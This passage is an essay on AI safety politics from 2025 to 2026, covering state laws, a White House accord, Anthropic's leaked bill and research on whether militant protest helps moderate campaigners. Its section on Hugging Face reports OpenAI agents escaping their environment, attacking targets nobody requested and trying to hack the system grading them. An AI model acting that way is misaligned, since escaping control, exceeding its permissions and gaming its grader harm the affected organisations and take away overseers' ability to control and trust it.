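| RAISE, as agreed with Hochul in December 2025 | No ban, but developers must follow their published plans | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat |

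Under either law, a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has done most of what the state asks.

SB 53 owes most to negotiation. No major accident preceded it, and much of it requires what leading companies had already promised in their voluntary policies. But the campaign for SB 1047 probably made it possible, since Newsom, when he vetoed that bill, had promised to keep working on the subject, and companies had seen how much stricter a law could be. Nobody can say exactly how much negotiation and the earlier campaign each contributed.

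The New York record is easier to interpret, because we can compare the bill the legislature passed with the version the governor accepted. Bores and Gounardes got a strong bill through despite industry opposition, and negotiations with Hochul then cut its fines to a tenth. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass both states' laws. For New York, this fits the final agreement in December better than the legislature's vote in June, when one of his co-founders, Jack Clark, was publicly complaining that the bill was too broad.

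Amodei says Anthropic has since pressed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in an Illinois law, SB 315, that he considers the strongest in the country, 凤凰网 reports. Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If both men are right, two companies that publicly favoured regulation were lobbying in opposite directions, and voters had no easy way to find out.

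### What happened at Hugging Face

California and New York passed their laws before any AI system had done much damage by itself. Then, in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where the company was running them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was very small. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

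OpenAI paused part of its work, and its leaders began to talk differently. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Amodei published his essay within a week. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

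Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Neither man meant stopping, and Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be.

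ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips during a slowdown, did not join the calls for one either. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not.

The attack on Hugging Face is a likely cause of the change of tone. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons, and the other is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Pachocki wrote his post two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so Coxon's warning cannot explain it, though the warning may have encouraged Amodei's post. Employees had also asked in July for a way to slow down, and the attack gave them an example that was hard to dismiss.

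### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei notes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to hold back their next products closely resembles such an agreement.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. A professional society of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and said that anyone who thinks competition is dangerous should take the argument to Congress. The rule is sensible because companies that agree to go slowly aren't always protecting the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of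 agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement. That would not stop a state or a customer from suing, so a secure exemption would have to come from Congress. Companies can ask for one together, because the Supreme Court protects joint lobbying.

None of this prevents a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed its next model. Bengio made this point in September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, telling the diplomats that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and "They can." He also advised governments not to count on companies doing so, and asked them to license frontier AI as they license medicines and nuclear power. Antitrust law gives companies a good reason to ask for legislation, but it is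 a weaker excuse for not slowing down in the meantime.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration had mostly resisted binding rules but was reconsidering before the summer's attacks. In May, the Future of Life Institute's view was that Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had been a "wakeup call" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). A draft executive order that month would have given the government 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

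On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

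The companies and a White House task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

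Incidents probably did more than campaigns to produce the accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack only a month earlier. Industry influence better explains why the accord is mild. Meta and Nvidia could sign because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, and a company can hire an auditor without giving it nearly that much access. The accord's effect will depend on which auditors the companies hire and what those auditors are allowed to publish.

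### Anthropic's leaked bill

Supporters of engagement argue that a leading AI company has access in Washington that campaigners lack, and can use it to ask for strict laws. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, so outsiders could see what one company had asked for.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long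 as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found two large steps backwards in the draft. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

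Anthropic's draft also made a model much harder to block. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for model safety, so with state laws set aside, only Congress could tighten the rules.

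Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. He thought the rest came from Anthropic protecting itself from a capricious government. Anthropic had some reason to do so, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A judge would be a reasonable safeguard against that kind of order, but the draft also protected every other developer, including careless ones.

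Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within three days. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He defended the damage thresholds as copied from California law but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace dangers, without making the power easy to abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, since a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent.

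The draft also fell short of the standard in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which had said that Congress should not override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. Cimino in effect admitted this by promising to bring the wording closer to that framework.

Amodei took responsibility in his December post, while playing down the draft's importance. He said some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language, and that the result was not even a first draft of a complete bill. He had not read it. He wrote that if he had been seriously trying to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. His account makes a deliberate plan to weaken regulation less likely. But a draft from a leading company can shape a negotiation whether or not its chief executive has read it,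 and Mowshowitz thought this one showed what Anthropic would settle for.

Anthropic has since committed itself to more. In November Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. In his December post he added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Critics of the leak deserve much of the credit for Anthropic's clearer position on state laws, because they objected to specific wording and the company promised within days to revise it. They deserve less credit for the limits on speed, which Amodei had already raised in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wants a pause as soon as possible and an international deal, because he thinks making the risk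 very small would take many years of slower progress.

Engagement does badly on this test, though not in every respect. Anthropic used its access to Congress to offer a draft weaker than a bill two members had already introduced, and people without that access got the company to promise a revision. Amodei says the company used its access in several states to ask for more than the law required, but outsiders can rarely check such accounts. A CCOPS law requires police to publish what they want before a council votes on it, but nobody has to publish a draft that a company gives to a congressional office. The advocates saw Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

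## Which groups campaign together, and whether militants help moderates

The advocates who got Anthropic to revise its draft bill worry mainly about catastrophe. Campaigners for algorithmic justice also want binding laws for AI companies and often face the same lobbyists. But the two groups have rarely worked together, partly because of an argument that began in March 2023.

### The pause letter and the reply

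Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. The signatories warned about propaganda, lost jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humans.

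"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google over that paper. Within days she and her co-authors Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media. But they thought that talk of imaginary digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed the distraction on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what they build, rather than a pause.

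Many campaigners for algorithmic justice had supported bans on police face recognition, so they objected to this reason for stopping a technology rather than to stopping one at all. Their claim that the danger was imaginary is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Their complaint about concentrated power has held up better, and some people in AI safety now make it too. The two camps are still distinct, though. NPR's guide to the debate, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), describes a range of competing ideologies instead of two sides.

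### Defeating a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill threatened nearly every AI campaign. Algorithmic justice groups could have lost laws against discriminatory hiring software, and musicians could have lost a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. AI safety groups could have lost the bills then before legislators in California and New York.

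More than 140 organisations signed a joint letter against the clause, including the civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center and a union of Google workers. Encode, the Future of Life Institute, child safety groups and 40 state attorneys general from both parties campaigned against it. Dario Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children and musicians, then decided it did not protect them well enough. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

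That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Still, the coalition won. Its members could cooperate because they only had to agree that states should be free to pass AI laws. San Diego's alliance against streetlight cameras worked similarly. The moratorium's opponents would have found it harder to draft a law together, since they would have had to decide which harms to put first. Their victory was also incomplete, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

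### The argument over a broad movement

Some extinction-focused campaigners want a permanent alliance with people who have more immediate complaints about AI. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the AI news site Transformer, makes their case. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law whatever safety researchers do, and that organised voters will decide what goes into it. Researchers cannot match the industry's money. One network of pro-AI political groups says it has raised $140 million, more than 200 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

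John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants to recruit people who are worried about their children or about a data centre near their home. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach that subject. McCoy calls job losses and surveillance symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires control the technology.

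Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, fears that if safety groups take up everyone's concerns, legislators will drop extinction risk, and that popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres may make poor policy. He believes that the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, similarly worries that passionate allies who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the safety groups, and gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

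Both sides can cite a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy's side concludes that the issue needs allies to get onto the agenda. But allies who rank extinction last would also have little reason to defend provisions on it when legislators start cutting a bill. William Gamson found that protest groups with one demand did better than those with several, which gives Leicht some support, although Gamson studied single groups, not alliances.

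The elections of 3 November 2026 showed how much support the immediate issues can attract. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them to restrict data center construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

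No protest against superintelligence has produced nearly this many votes, which is good evidence for McCoy and Sherman. The voters' reasons also support Leicht, because a company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power and cleaning up its generators, or by building in another county, and then train whatever model it liked. The two campaigns share a target, because MIRI's treaty also depends on limiting the computers available for training. But local votes will slow AI only if companies run short of other places to build.

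One alliance, between Senator Bernie Sanders and MIRI, has so far kept extinction risk in its programme. In February 2026, Sanders visited MIRI's offices to talk to its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he later introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence outright. He has spent his career campaigning against billionaires, but his case against the AI companies still includes extinction risk. PauseAI US, which also wants Republican support, welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided that they support a pause.

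### How militants could help or hurt

Groups in a movement can also have similar goals but disagree about tactics. Militants might help moderates by making them look reasonable. People who see one group blocking a road may think better of the group with a petition. Officials may also come to see the moderates as reasonable, and offer them a deal they would otherwise have refused because they prefer it to dealing with the militants. But militants might hurt moderates if the public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members.

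The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term "radical flank effect", studied the money that outsiders gave to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the militant Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most militant groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the militants by supporting moderates. He also noted that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met demands that moderates had made for years.

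Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, points out serious gaps in its evidence. Haines had to estimate or omit 46% of the income figures. He gave groups such as the Black Panthers some of the credit but had no income figures for them. Donors might also have given more as they came to sympathise with the cause, whatever the militants did.

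### Two experiments on contrast

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about two invented groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's tactics and demands, and always described the second group as moderate.

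In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group's extreme version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7 for animal rights and out of 100 for climate.

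| | First group peaceful | First group extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate group gained a little support in both experiments, because people thought it less radical and identified with it more. In the animal rights experiment, the extreme group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. Extreme tactics did not change people's views on the wider cause. Extreme demands made little difference to support for the moderate group, which suggests that the public pays more attention to campaigners' tactics than to their demands.

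Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours contrast, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears of a second group months later might remember only that activists throw stones. Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups, but in real campaigns a movement's opponents do this whenever they can.

### Just Stop Oil

In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil spent most of a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards.

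Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to become more supportive of the charity. The work became a journal article, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Simpson had also led the earlier experiments, so the two studies are not fully independent.

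The rise of 3.3 percentage points is weaker evidence than the link between awareness and support. A United Nations climate conference overlapped with the protests, and Social Change Lab accepts that news coverage of it could explain the overall increase. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) nevertheless presents the rise as 2.02 million new supporters. The fund finances groups that use these tactics and helped finance Just Stop Oil. The conference would not obviously produce the link between awareness and support, but that link is a correlation.

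People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies either. The relationship was slightly negative, though too weak to distinguish from chance. A charity can therefore become more popular without its policies gaining support. This matters for AI because PauseAI cares more about getting a treaty than about being popular.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, but the coverage was mostly hostile. The group wanted the government to stop issuing oil and gas licences, and articles about the licences became more common when it was in the news. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately.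 The researchers found no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or the licences. Politicians also cited the protests to justify harsher penalties for protesters.

### Studies that disagree

Other experiments suggest that radicals do not reliably help moderates. *They're going too far* tested 1,407 Austrians and found that a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments on British and American protests, and moderates benefited in only one.

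The largest test found that extreme protests did not help a moderate group. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a representative sample of 8,001 French people read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the group that held it and climate policies such as a carbon tax. Six earlier experiments, published as *The activist's dilemma* (2020), also found that extreme tactics reduce support for a movement, and in five of them support for its central cause fell too.

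A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that militants sometimes help moderates and sometimes harm them, and concluded that harm is more likely when militants use violence. Overall, the evidence suggests that disruptive but non-violent militants give a small benefit to moderates who keep their distance from them. The evidence that militants win support for the policy itself is much weaker.

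### Hunger strikes and arrests at AI companies

AI protesters have been mild by these standards. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had found a one-day PauseAI protest frustrating and thought campaigners had to come back every day to get a company's attention.

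Trazzi then organised a march called Stop the AI Race, which gathered at Anthropic's office in March 2026. Its main demand was that company leaders commit to a pause if all their rivals paused too. Holly Elmore and Nate Soares spoke, and between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer. The turnout suggests that moderate demands and legal tactics do not draw large crowds by themselves.

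The protests became more confrontational that autumn. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, AI researchers and local residents demonstrated at its headquarters (Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*), and police arrested some protesters (Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there.

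Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI. His other demands include that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and put a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on its products (Davis (2026), *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He set eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them were met (TechSpot (2026), *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). He told reporters that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad publicity for Anthropic and that OpenAI might be next (Ferreira (2026), *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

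Most campaigners have not gone this far. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, writes that AI safety advocates call the danger urgent but few of them will consider drastic measures. Their caution can be principled and fits the evidence on militancy, but it may make ordinary people doubt that the advocates believe their own warnings. Elmore made a similar complaint about safety researchers who work at the AI companies.

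### Threats and a firebombing

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist. Reports described him as a senior member of Stop AI, a civil disobedience group. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within 48 hours of the attack, but they had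 no known connection with the first man.

PauseAI distanced itself publicly and at once, which is the response the Austrian experiment supports. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, did the same in an earlier case. It parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

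Many people outside the movement reacted very differently to the firebombing, joking about it on Reddit and Instagram and asking where they could contribute to the attackers' bail. The attack may therefore have hurt AI safety groups' popularity less than the violence studies would predict, though people who post jokes are not a representative sample of the public. Transformer argues that a larger movement would give angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but a larger movement might also frighten a greater number of unstable people.

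### Whether the findings apply to AI

None of these studies tested AI protests, which differ in ways that matter. In the Just Stop Oil survey, 92% of respondents said they had heard of the group, and half already supported Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab thinks the contrast works best in large movements whose factions people can easily tell apart. Few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, partly because their names are similar. A newspaper reader may learn that an attacker posted in PauseAI's forum but not that PauseAI forbids even trespassing.

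The tactics also differ. The experiments tested tactics that obstruct or threaten other people, whereas a hunger striker harms only himself and a firebombing is worse than anything in the invented articles. Researchers cannot test how the public would react if someone killed an AI executive.

It is also unclear which moderates would benefit. If militants can make companies as well as other campaigners look moderate, protests against all frontier AI could help a company such as Anthropic present its own safety proposals as sensible, and voters might settle for those instead of PauseAI's. This would be a success for Anthropic and possibly for safety, but not for the protesters.

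Lawmakers may respond to stronger demands even if the public responds mainly to tactics. The fight over SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, probably made the milder SB 53 easier to pass, and it did not involve property destruction. Haines makes a similar argument about the civil rights laws, but the surveys and experiments did not study legislators or company executives.

Campaigners will therefore have trouble telling whether a protest worked. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on the eighth day of Callender's strike, and Callender was still outside two days later. Training had been due to start in November, so the company had probably decided to postpone it before Callender stopped eating.
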